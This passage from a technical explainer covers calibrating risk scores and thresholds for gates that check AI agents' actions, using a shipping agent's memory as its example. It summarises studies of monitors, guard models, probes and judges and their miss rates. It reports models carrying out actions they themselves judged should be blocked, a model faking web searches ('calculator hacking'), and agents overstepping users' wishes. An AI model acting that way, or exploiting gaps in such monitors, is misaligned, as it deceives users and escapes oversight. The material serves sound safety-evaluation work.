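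Results also depend on what counts as one case. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 per prediction. Its precision was 14.5% per stay and about 4% per prediction. An agent may likewise receive the same memory many times in one task. In the coding runs, 88% of one memory system's deliveries repeated text that the agent could still see. The same gate could therefore have very different precision per order and per retrieval.

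### Where the comparison with memory fails

The victim of a fraudulent payment usually notices and reports it to the bank, and the dispute identifies fraud as the reason. A customer whose parcel goes missing knows only that it hasn't arrived. She may never learn whether an agent used an old address or the courier made a mistake, so the shop has to investigate the cause of each failure itself. The shop also has far fewer cases than Stripe, which can pool payments from hundreds of thousands of businesses.

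Sepsis alerts also differ from blocks because the hospital can still find out whether the patient has sepsis, whereas a shop that blocks a delivery can't see how it would have turned out. Alerts can lead to earlier treatment and so change the outcome, but Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the new model went live. The hospitals could therefore evaluate a score in use without withholding its alerts from some patients. To evaluate its score, a shop with a blocking gate needs to release some blocked deliveries at random or check them.

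A hospital can also label a sepsis case by checking whether the patient meets the criteria, whereas the shop has to judge whether a failure would have happened without the memory. An AI agent can change more abruptly than a population of patients, since a change of model can suddenly make old outcomes less useful for predicting new ones.

None of the memory products or studies described so far comes with a published calibration of a risk score against outcomes in live use. *Delivered, Not Used* comes closest to ordinary work, but it labels the effects of memories without testing whether any score predicted them. A maker may have unpublished results of this kind. Until one publishes them, a shop that installs a memory gate has to produce the evidence itself, and it is easiest to start before the gate begins blocking orders.

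## Using synthetic outcomes alongside a few real ones

Until the shop has collected its own outcomes, most of its labelled failures will be synthetic, meaning they come from a simulator, a planted fault or a model's judgement. Suppose it has run thousands of simulated orders with planted address errors and knows the results of a few dozen real orders. It can use both sets, but it first has to work out how they differ and which differences it can correct.

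| Difference | Can the shop correct it? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Yes, if scores behave the same way within each class | An estimate of the real failure rate |
| Mix of memories and actions | Yes, for the kinds that the simulator includes | The share of each kind in real orders |
| How failures arise | Only in part | Real failures with known causes |
| Severity | Mostly | Order values and refund records |
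| Reliability of the label | On average | A random sample of carefully checked outcomes |

Synthetic and real failures can arise in different ways, and this difference is the hardest to correct. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) acknowledges that the faults it injects are idealised and deterministic, while real ones are often random and ambiguous, and that its sandbox leaves out human error and policy changes at outside services. In code generation, *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) found that models fail differently on synthetic tasks than on real projects, where they often get the structure of objects wrong. A simulator can similarly produce many contradictory addresses but no case of a customer who moved without telling anyone.

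Labels can also be wrong without anyone noticing. During pilot runs, the sandbox in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) returned incorrect results in four ways without raising an error. For example, it ignored misspelled field names, so a query meant to select a few records returned the whole database. Another fault hid the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure, and they found that fault only by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. They invalidated six pilot runs and discarded 45 more.

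### Correcting the base rate

Let π₀ be the failure rate in the synthetic data and π the rate in real orders. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action with score s will fail are

P(failure | s) / P(no failure | s) = [P(s | failure) / P(s | no failure)] × π/(1 − π).

The ratio in square brackets depends only on how the scores are distributed among failures and among non-failures. If it is the same in both settings, dividing the real odds by the synthetic odds cancels it, which leaves

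real odds = synthetic odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this correction, and *Shift Happens* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for probabilities.

A score of 0.9 fitted on data in which half the actions fail corresponds to odds of 9. At a real base rate of 2%, the correction multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.98, which gives odds of 0.184 and a probability of about 0.155. This is above the shop's threshold of 0.10 for a €50 box of coffee, so the gate should still block the order. The equivalent threshold for uncorrected scores is about 0.845, so a shop that applied 0.10 to them would block far too many orders.

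Precision falls in the same way. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 90% when half the actions fail. At a base rate of 2%, it blocks 18 failures and 98 harmless actions per 1,000, so its precision is 18/116, or 15.5%. This matches the result for the score of 0.9 because the detector's recall is 9 times its false-alarm rate, and a score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1.

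The correction subtracts 3.9 from the log-odds of every score. This changes the calibration intercept but not the slope, so the correction can't fix scores that are too extreme or badly ranked.

The shop also needs a value for π, and it can estimate one without any labelled outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends choosing the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely. In a simpler version, the shop counts how many real orders the detector flags. If it flags a share q,

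π = (q − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10).

When the detector flags 11.6% of orders, the estimated base rate π is 2%. But if its false-alarm rate on real orders is 12% instead of the assumed 10%, it flags 13.6% of orders and the estimate rises to 4.5%, although the true base rate is still 2%. For rare failures, it is safer to estimate the base rate from a random sample of confirmed addresses.

### When scores change within a class

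The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the base rate changes while the score distributions for failures and non-failures stay the same. This is plausible for a disease that becomes rarer but causes the same symptoms. Planted faults may violate the assumption because they are easier to detect than natural ones. If the detector catches 50% of real failures instead of 90%, its precision at a 2% base rate is 9.3%, and it should no longer block the €50 box.

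Harmless cases can differ too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a curated set of harmless prompts, stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts but exceeded it on prompts from real users, which tend to score higher. Thresholds transferred better, though still imperfectly, between two collections of real prompts. The small size of the Dolly sample doesn't explain the extra false alarms, because thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts produced fewer.

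The shop has plenty of harmless real orders, so it should measure its false-alarm rate on those and use the simulator only for failures. Strict thresholds still need particular care. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one set of generated faces worked reasonably well on a set of real photographs, but under more realistic conditions performance deteriorated quickly at the stricter settings. Thresholds also transferred poorly from one synthetic set to another, so good results with one simulator are weak evidence that another will work.

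### Reweighting the mix

Importance weighting corrects the mix of synthetic cases. Each case's weight is the share of its kind in real use divided by that kind's share in the simulation. In the earlier example of a gate that misses only unreported moves, the tester planted equal numbers of contradictions and moves, but nine in ten real failures came from moves. The weights are therefore 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for contradictions and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for moves, which raise the estimated miss rate from 30% to 54%.

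Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. With 100 simulated failures of each kind, the effective sample size is 122 instead of 200 by a common measure (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). Uncertainty about the real mix adds to the imprecision. If the shop inferred "nine in ten" from ten real failures, the true share could be from about 55% to nearly 100%, which puts the miss rate between 33% and 60%. Reweighting also can't make up for missing cases if the simulator contains no unreported moves.

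The base-rate correction is a special case of reweighting. If 50% of synthetic outcomes are failures but the real rate is 2%, each synthetic failure gets a weight of 0.04 and each synthetic non-failure a weight of 1.96. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that developers can use the same weights to adjust a classifier's probabilities or to retrain it.

### Using real orders without labels

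The shop will also have thousands of real orders whose outcomes nobody has investigated. Prediction-powered inference combines cheap predictions for many such cases with real labels for a few. It uses the labelled cases to measure how wrong the predictions are on average, then corrects for that error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator as

λ × (average prediction for unlabelled cases) + average of (outcome − λ × prediction) for labelled cases,

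where λ controls how much the predictions count.

Suppose a language model reads the records of 10,000 orders and marks 4% as memory-caused failures. Staff investigate another 400 orders chosen at random and find 12 such failures (3%), while the model marks 18 (4.5%). With λ = 1, the estimated failure rate is 4% + 3% − 4.5% = 2.5%. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the model's judgements are poor, as long as the staff's labels are correct.

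The gain in precision depends on how closely predictions track outcomes. With the best λ and very many unlabelled orders, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of their correlation. For recalibrated score A that square is 0.34 (its resolution divided by its uncertainty), so 400 labels would give about the same precision as 600 labels used alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues show in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that a popular version, which chooses λ from the data, does worse than real labels alone unless the correlation exceeds a level that depends on the number of labels. Tuning λ on the labels is therefore risky when a shop has few of them.

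The staff's sample must also represent the orders the shop wants to draw conclusions about, so a shop with a live gate needs to release some blocked orders at random here too.

### Deciding how much synthetic cases count

Sometimes the shop has labelled real orders in the score range it cares about, but too few to rely on. Suppose it has corrected the base rate and the mix, and one score band contains 1,000 synthetic orders, 300 of which failed, and 40 real orders, 2 of which failed. Pooling them gives a failure rate of 302/1,040, or 29%, while the real orders alone give 5%.

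A power prior is a compromise between these. It raises the likelihood of the synthetic data to a power between 0 and 1, which for simple counts means multiplying the numbers of failures and non-failures by that power. *From priors to performance* (2026) gives the approximate effective sample size as the power times the number of cases. With a power of 0.02, the 1,000 synthetic orders count as 20, of which 6 failed, and the estimate is (6 + 2)/(20 + 40) = 13.3%.

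| Synthetic orders count as | Estimated failure rate | Decision at a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Allow |
| 1.5 | 5.9% | Allow |
| 10 | 10% | Equal cost either way |
| 20 | 13.3% | Block |
| 1,000 | 29% | Block |

The decision depends entirely on whether the synthetic orders count as more or fewer than ten real ones, and developers could easily make that choice by intuition.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for this choice. For a single unknown failure rate, the best effective sample size E satisfies

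1/E = 1/N + 2D,

where N is the number of synthetic cases and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the synthetic distribution is from the real one. For rates of 30% and 5%,

D = 0.3 ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.7 ln(0.70/0.95) = 0.324,

so E is about 1.5. Running the simulator a thousand times longer would hardly change this, because E can never exceed 1/(2D). A more accurate simulator would change it a lot. If 8% of the synthetic orders had failed, the same 1,000 would be worth about 58 real ones.

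The formula requires the real failure rate, which the shop is trying to find out. Two failures in 40 are compatible with rates from about 0.6% to 17%. Even at 17%, E is just under 10, so no rate in that range justifies counting the synthetic orders as 20. But Reznik's formula minimises prediction error, not the shop's costs. On average, blocking wastes €2.50 per €50 order if the true rate is 5%, and allowing wastes the same amount if it is 15%. Collecting more real outcomes from this band would help more than refining the discount.

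The data can also influence the discount. One method treats the power as unknown, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that this method never fully pools the two sources, even when they agree perfectly. Another method mixes an informative prior with a vague one. Suppose the shop gives equal weight to a prior worth 20 synthetic orders and to a flat prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. Two failures in 40 fit the synthetic prior badly, so its weight drops from 50% to 23%. The estimated failure rate is then 8.5%, and the gate allows the order.

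### Adding synthetic data to a conformal threshold

A discount gives an estimate but no guarantee about the miss rate. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents GESPI, a method that comes with a guarantee. GESPI runs an existing statistical procedure three times: on the real data with an error target of α, on the real data with a looser target of α + ε, and on the pooled real and synthetic data with a target of α. For a blocking threshold, its rule amounts to taking the middle of the three results.

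Suppose the shop has 9 real failures, a 5% target for the miss rate and a looser target of 10%. Conformal risk control needs 19 failures for the 5% target, so with 9 the threshold has to be 0, which blocks everything. For the 10% target, the threshold can be as high as the lowest score among the 9, say 0.45. If the pooled data give a threshold of 0.30, the shop uses it, but if they give 0.60, the shop uses 0.45, the highest the 10% target allows.

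The miss rate is then at most 10% on average over possible samples of real failures, however bad the synthetic data are. Pooling alone gives no such limit, because a large synthetic set can outweigh the real failures. The 10% limit comes entirely from the 9 real failures, so the shop could have achieved it without a simulator by using a threshold of 0.45. Good synthetic data can bring the actual miss rate closer to 5% without the shop having to block everything.

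Bashari and colleagues applied GESPI to predictions of protein structure, with targets of 5% and 10%. For one protein, the method that used only real data rejected the whole prediction. GESPI rejected 85.6% of it, and the error measure for the accepted part was about 7%. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025), by Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, describes an earlier method that matches the ranks of real and synthetic scores but applies only to conformal prediction.

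GESPI could also work with gates that already set their thresholds by conformal risk control. *CORA* (2026) describes such a gate for agents that operate phone apps. The gate limits the share of all actions that are both executed and harmful. With a 1% limit, its formula requires at least 99 labelled actions before the gate can allow anything, so synthetic ones might help a new deployment.

### How well simulations predict real outcomes

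ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to check simulated agent failures. One language model imitates the tools that an agent uses, and another judges whether the agent did something risky. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be valid real-world failures. This suggests that many of the individual failures are realistic, but it doesn't show how often they occur in use.

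More recent studies compare rates. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), people replaced the simulated customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, close to its average of 50% with simulated customers. But the simulated rates were much too low for some tasks and much too high for others. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

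Part of the first gap probably comes from selection. The researchers sorted tasks by their results in five simulated runs, and a task with a 30% success rate has a 17% chance of failing all five. Selection does not explain other differences as easily. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On the full set of retail tasks, replacing only the model that played the customer changed the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

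In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and compared 31 simulators. For the 16 simulators in their main results, the average gap in success rates ranged from 9.6 points for GPT-4o to 22 points for HumanLike-7B, a model specialised in human-like behaviour. Groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, so the best simulators came fairly close on this measure.

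The simulated customers' behaviour was less realistic. They were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. This could make a memory test too easy, since an old address is unlikely to cause harm if the customer states her current one at the start. The human participants in both studies were also acting out written instructions, so their results may differ from those of real customers.

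The most direct comparison with actual use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, then again in real conversations after the new model was released.

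When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that also had a conventional test based on difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming no change from the previous model, although the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds.

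The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the source of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its real responses. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

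An error of this size matters a great deal for the shop. The corrected value of a 0.9 score is 15.5% at the predicted base rate of 2%, but it falls to 3.5% if the true rate is five times lower and rises to 50% if it is five times higher. These results suggest that the shop should replay its own past orders rather than invent new ones, run them in as exact a copy of the real system as possible, and compare any forecast with last month's failure rate before trusting it.

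Simulating a system with many tools is difficult, but giving the simulator more information helps. In a test on internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had one model imitate the tools and a second model try to tell the real session from the simulated one. The second model picked the simulated session as real 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had little information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Being indistinguishable to a language model is weaker evidence of a good simulation than reproducing the real failure rate. The study also used the same kind of automatic grader before and after release, so an error the grader makes both times would not show up as a forecasting error.

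Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that uses classifiers to decide which actions can proceed without the user's approval. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's results, the classifiers missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 95% interval for the real miss rate is roughly 8% to 30%, and the two sets contain different behaviour, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulator's error alone. But a developer who had seen only the synthetic result would have underestimated how often the classifiers miss overstepping.

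Simulations may be more useful for building a score than for calibrating it. In *SAFECAST* (2026), a robot-failure detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs had an F1 of 0.523 when tested on real runs, compared with 0.478 for one trained and calibrated only on real runs. Recalibrating AMV-Guard's score for AppWorld also required outcomes from AppWorld. *RATION* (2026) reports that building an agent's risk policies from synthetic requests changed the success rate of attacks by less than one percentage point on four benchmarks. But the comparison policies were built from benchmark runs, so this doesn't show that synthetic requests can replace those of real users.

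### Launching early or observing first

A shop with only a synthetic threshold can start blocking at once, or it can record scores without acting on them until real outcomes arrive. The argument for blocking at once is that only recording scores lets preventable failures happen. A shop that waits for 60 failures loses most of those 60 parcels. A rough threshold only has to be better than no gate, and the shop can improve it later.

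People who prefer to observe without blocking can argue that nobody knows whether a threshold set using synthetic outcomes is better than no gate. Blocking also prevents the real outcomes that would show whether it is, and staff who see many needless blocks may learn to override the gate even when it is right.

Much of this dispute depends on costs. The table shows the gate's net saving per 1,000 orders for the detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate in simulation, assuming a 2% base rate and a cost of €5 per block. It gives the saving if the simulated recall holds and if real recall is only 50%.

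| Order value | Recall 90% | Recall 50% | Recall needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €320 | −€40 | 54% |
| €150 | €2,120 | €960 | 17% |

For €50 boxes, the shop loses little by observing, and a moderately wrong simulator would make the gate a net cost. For €150 grinders, the gate saves more than it costs even if the simulator is badly wrong about recall, so waiting costs more than using it. For €2,000 machines, the average order has an expected loss of €40, which justifies a fixed rule without a score.

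The shop can also keep observing outcomes after launch by releasing a random 5% of the grinders it would have blocked. This costs about 5% of the benefit, or €106 per 1,000 orders. If the shop asks customers to confirm an address instead of blocking the order, it also learns from their answers how often remembered addresses are false.

Anthropic did not rely on synthetic evidence alone when it turned on auto mode by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes several months of tests, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers and an analysis of real sessions. The tests compared auto mode with an average user clicking through approval prompts, and by Anthropic's account auto mode was at least as safe on every measure. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the gate returns to manual approval. A shop could similarly hand orders to staff when its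 gate blocks more than expected.

### A procedure for the shipping agent

1. **Before any outcomes.** The shop confirms the address for every order above a fixed price. For all orders, it stores the score and a copy of the memory as it was at that moment. Staff may use the score to choose which orders to check first, but it blocks nothing.

2. **Simulation.** The shop replays past orders in a copy of its own system. It plants unreported moves, contradictions and wrong extractions, leaves some orders unchanged as controls and uses more than one model to play the customer. Staff first try to break the copy, for example with misspelled queries, to make sure that it reports errors. This step gives a recall for each kind of fault and the chance that a false address leads to harm, but no base rate.

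3. **Observation.** The score now runs silently on real orders, which gives the real false-alarm rate. The shop also asks 200 random customers to confirm their addresses. If 10 addresses are false and 40% of false addresses lead to harm, the base rate is about 2%, with a range of roughly 1% to 3.6% from the sample alone. Over that range, a synthetic score of 0.9 corresponds to a risk between 8% and 25%. The shop corrects its scores and writes down how many failures it expects in each score band.

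4. **A provisional gate.** The gate starts asking for confirmation of risky grinder orders and releases a random 5% of them unchecked. Coffee orders stay under observation, and the fixed rule still covers machines.

5. **The first recalibration.** After about 20 real failures, counting random releases by their weights, the shop compares them with its forecast. If it expected 30, it multiplies all odds by about two thirds, which lowers a corrected score of 0.155 to 0.109. With so few failures, the true value could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. That is enough to continue stopping grinders, whose threshold is 3.3%, but it doesn't settle the matter for coffee at 10%. The shop leaves the slope alone for now.

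With about 60 failures, the shop can set the threshold from real outcomes alone. The simulator is still useful for testing new versions and for studying failures too rare or too damaging to wait for. Williams and colleagues suggest looking for such failures by oversampling risky situations and then correcting for the oversampling.

At each stage the shop should compare simulation with reality on more than the overall failure rate. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends also comparing rankings, success rates, records of individual runs and safety incidents. A simulator that predicts the right number of lost parcels for the wrong reasons may become inaccurate as soon as the product range changes.

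Some events should prompt a revision before the next planned one:

- **The agent or its memory model changes.** According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), updating a language model can shift the false-alarm rate of a safety detector built on it, even when the detector still ranks cases equally well. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless inputs restores the rate only if they come from the population on which developers validated the threshold. The shop should therefore rescore recent real orders and repeat the simulation.
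- **The share of flagged orders moves.** If it rises from 11.6% to 15% over 1,000 orders, chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the base rate or the scores have changed, and a new sample of confirmed addresses can help tell which.
- **Failures in a score band fall outside the range that the forecast allows.** The shop should reduce the weight of synthetic cases in that band, or drop them.
- **A new kind of failure appears.** One is enough if it is serious. The shop adds a fixed rule for it straight away and then adds it to the simulator.
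- **Costs change.** The shop needs a new threshold but can keep the probabilities.

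## Safety scores for other AI actions

An agent can do harm even without a bad memory, for example by following an instruction hidden in a web page or deleting files that its user meant to keep. Developers check for such actions with activation probes, guard models and model judges. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input. A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and a judge is a general-purpose model used to allow or reject proposed actions.

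*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a probe can rank actions perfectly and still be useless for deciding which ones to block. The study put three open-weight models in a simulated workspace. Each scenario gives the model a task, some facts, a policy and a set of tools. In one version, the model judges a proposed tool call by answering "allow" or "block", and in the other, it chooses its next tool call. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's internal states in the judging version to separate permitted calls from prohibited ones, then applied the same probe to the internal states in the choosing version.

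| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, inherited threshold | Balanced accuracy, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

With Qwen, the probe ranked every prohibited action above every permitted one, but its balanced accuracy was no better than guessing. All the scores must therefore have been on the same side of the threshold, so a gate using the probe would have blocked everything or nothing. After the threshold was refitted on 24 labelled states from 12 scenarios, the probe made about three errors on average on 96 states from 48 other scenarios.

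Refitting the threshold works only if the score still ranks cases well in the new setting. The researchers picked the layers in the table as illustrations, and this test didn't hold out whole families of scenarios. In a stricter test that did, the best AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral, and no threshold can make up for the loss in ranking accuracy. A developer who moves a score to a new setting should therefore measure AUROC there before changing the threshold. If the ranking has held up, a few dozen labelled cases may be enough to refit the threshold; otherwise, the developer needs a better score.

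The study also found that models can prefer an action they have correctly judged should be blocked. In 60 scenarios where the forbidden action was possible, this happened in 16 for Qwen, 35 for Mistral and all 60 for Gemma. Changing the internal state that drives the judgement affected the preferred action at most 3.6% as much as an equal-sized intervention aimed at the action itself. An agent that answers "block" may therefore go ahead anyway, so separate code has to stop the call.

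### One threshold for many kinds of input

A threshold can also be wrong for parts of a single setting. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from about 165,000 safe examples alone. The detector groups a language model's internal states on these examples into 50 to 200 clusters. It scores a new input by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, so an unusual input gets a high score.

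For LLaMA3-8B, the detector's average AUROC was 0.937 over three kinds of unsafe content. At a threshold that flags 5% of safe inputs, it caught 45.7% of the unsafe ones. But the false-alarm rate varied widely between clusters of inputs. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, the detector flagged no safe inputs in 71 and more than half of them in 7. A company whose everyday requests fell into one of those 7 clusters would find the detector unusable, whatever its overall false-alarm rate.

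The researchers corrected this by giving each cluster c its own mapping from the score s to a probability,

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_c s + b_c)).

Many clusters contain few labelled inputs or none, so the method first fits one pair of values, a₀ and b₀, to all the labels together. It then fits a separate pair for each cluster, with a penalty for moving away from the common pair. If a cluster has many labels, its values can move far from a₀ and b₀. A cluster without labels keeps the common pair.

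The labeled examples were 1% of the unsafe inputs, 1% of the inputs from two harmless datasets that the detector had never seen, and half of the ordinary safe inputs. The table shows results on the remaining data, with the threshold again set to flag 5% of ordinary safe inputs.

| Model | AUROC before and after | Recall before and after | False alarms on new harmless data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
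| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 → 0.978 | 13.7% → 91.3% | 15.5% → 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 → 0.985 | 0% → 97.8% | 83.2% → 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 → 0.962 | 0.4% → 68.1% | 62.2% → 2.6% |

AUROC could rise because the separate maps reorder inputs from different clusters.

One per cent here is about 3,100 unsafe examples. With only about ten, AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89 across six models, still better than before recalibration. The gain also depends on unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs falling into different clusters. Half of the unsafe inputs were in two to nine clusters, half of the new harmless inputs were in one to three, and no cluster was in both groups. Much of the recalibration therefore consists of identifying which clusters are likely to contain unsafe inputs. A new kind of harm in a cluster without labels would get only the common fit. The probabilities also reflect a test pool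 in which more than half of the inputs are unsafe, so they need a base-rate correction before anyone applies a cost-based threshold.

The same approach would suit a memory score when each memory type has few known failures, because it pulls each type's fit toward a shared fit while still letting the types differ.

### Calibration tests of guard models

An early comparison, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), found that ECE varied considerably between guard models. Under jailbreak attacks, their confidence was generally less reliable for users' prompts than for models' responses.

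Later papers report better calibration for some guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) uses a common version of ECE that compares a guard's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. As with risk scores, a low ECE doesn't show that the guard can tell harmful inputs from safe ones.

That paper compares two guards for text and images. One outputs only a label, and its ECE was 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by the same constant, reduced this to 1.5%. The other guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, probably because too many harmless inputs tied with harmful ones at the top score, where no threshold can separate them.

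*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. The paper also counts how often each guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. This measure is useful for a gate that sends doubtful cases to a person, because nobody will review a harmful action that the guard confidently rates as safe.

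Sending doubtful cases to a person also requires a threshold, and *UniGuard* (2026) tested whether such a threshold transfers to three unseen benchmarks. The researchers set it so that the guard would decide at least 80% of development cases itself and defer the rest. Without calibration, the guard decided about 41% of cases on two of the benchmarks and only 34% on the third, ATBench, where reviewers would have had to handle the other 66%. The guard's F1 on the cases it decides can still be high, because it decides only the easy ones. *UniGuard* reports that adding a calibration term to the training made the threshold transfer better.

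Benchmark builders choose how much harmful content to include, so none of these results shows that content scored at 10% risk is harmful 10% of the time in real traffic.

### Model judges and human graders

Many judges return only a yes or a no, which leaves no probability to calibrate, but researchers can still measure their errors. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that test the security of computer systems. A client hires such testers to attack some systems and leave others alone, so a single call to the wrong server can be a serious breach.

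The benchmark contains 100 agent runs with 4,897 tool calls. Five professional penetration testers labelled each call as within the client's limits or a violation, and the majority label was final. About 377 calls (7.7%) were violations, and the researchers did not add more to raise the rate. This rate doesn't represent ordinary work, because they designed the tasks so that the shortest route to the goal breaks a rule.

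They tested eight judges, each with five amounts of information. The table shows a selection of the results. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and the share of calls flagged.

| Judge | Information beyond the general policy and the proposed call | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | $0.79 |
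| GLM-5.2 | User's request and earlier calls | 50% | 87% | 7.2% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Everything | 53% | 86% | 6.4% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | User's request | 39% | 94% | 12.5% | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Everything | 46% | 84% | 8.1% | $17.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User's request | 42% | 81% | 9.2% | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User's request and earlier calls | 58% | 43% | 2.5% | $4.37 |

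Recall was close to zero for seven of the eight judges without the user's request, because the request contains the client's limits. DriftGuard was likewise much worse at ranking memories without the record of the agent's earlier actions.

Adding the earlier calls to Sonnet's input cut its recall from 81% to 43% and its false-alarm rate from 9.2% to 2.5%. The model and its instructions were the same, but the extra context made it much more lenient. A developer who adds context to a judge should measure its error rates again, even if the new information looks harmless.

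Caldwell and colleagues recommend giving GLM-5.2 the request and earlier calls when cost matters, and giving Opus only the request when a missed violation would be very serious. Per 1,000 calls, Opus catches about 5 more violations than GLM-5.2 and raises about 49 more false alarms. The extra API cost is only a dollar, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether one missed violation is worse than about nine false alarms.

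The graders disagreed on 11.9% of the calls, or about 583, which is more than the number of violations. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers scored each grader against the majority of the others, F1 averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. The best judge, GLM-5.2 with all the information, reached 0.66, a little above the lowest-scoring grader.

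A majority vote hides this disagreement. If three graders call an action a violation and two don't, the benchmark counts a judge that allows it as wrong. If the judge gives probabilities, a developer could instead use 0.6, the share of graders who called the action a violation, as the target score. If the judge only answers yes or no, separate results for unanimous and disputed actions would show whether it makes clear mistakes or only agrees with the minority of graders.

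Small differences between judges probably mean little. If all 377 violations were independent, a recall of 87% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Violations in the same run are often related, so the real margin is probably larger. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published more error rates for a gate in everyday use than most developers have. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. A fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage with written reasoning reviews only what the filter flags. Adding the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to the 17% given earlier on the 52 real cases of overstepping.

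Whether that trade is worth making depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't say. Suppose they make up 100 of every 100,000 actions. The second stage then prevents about 8,090 needless blocks and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions, so it is worthwhile unless one missed dangerous action does more harm than about 780 needless blocks. Anthropic says a needless block usually leads to just one retry, so the second stage makes sense when a miss could misplace a file, but perhaps not when it could damage a production database. For irreversible actions, a developer could let the fast filter decide alone.

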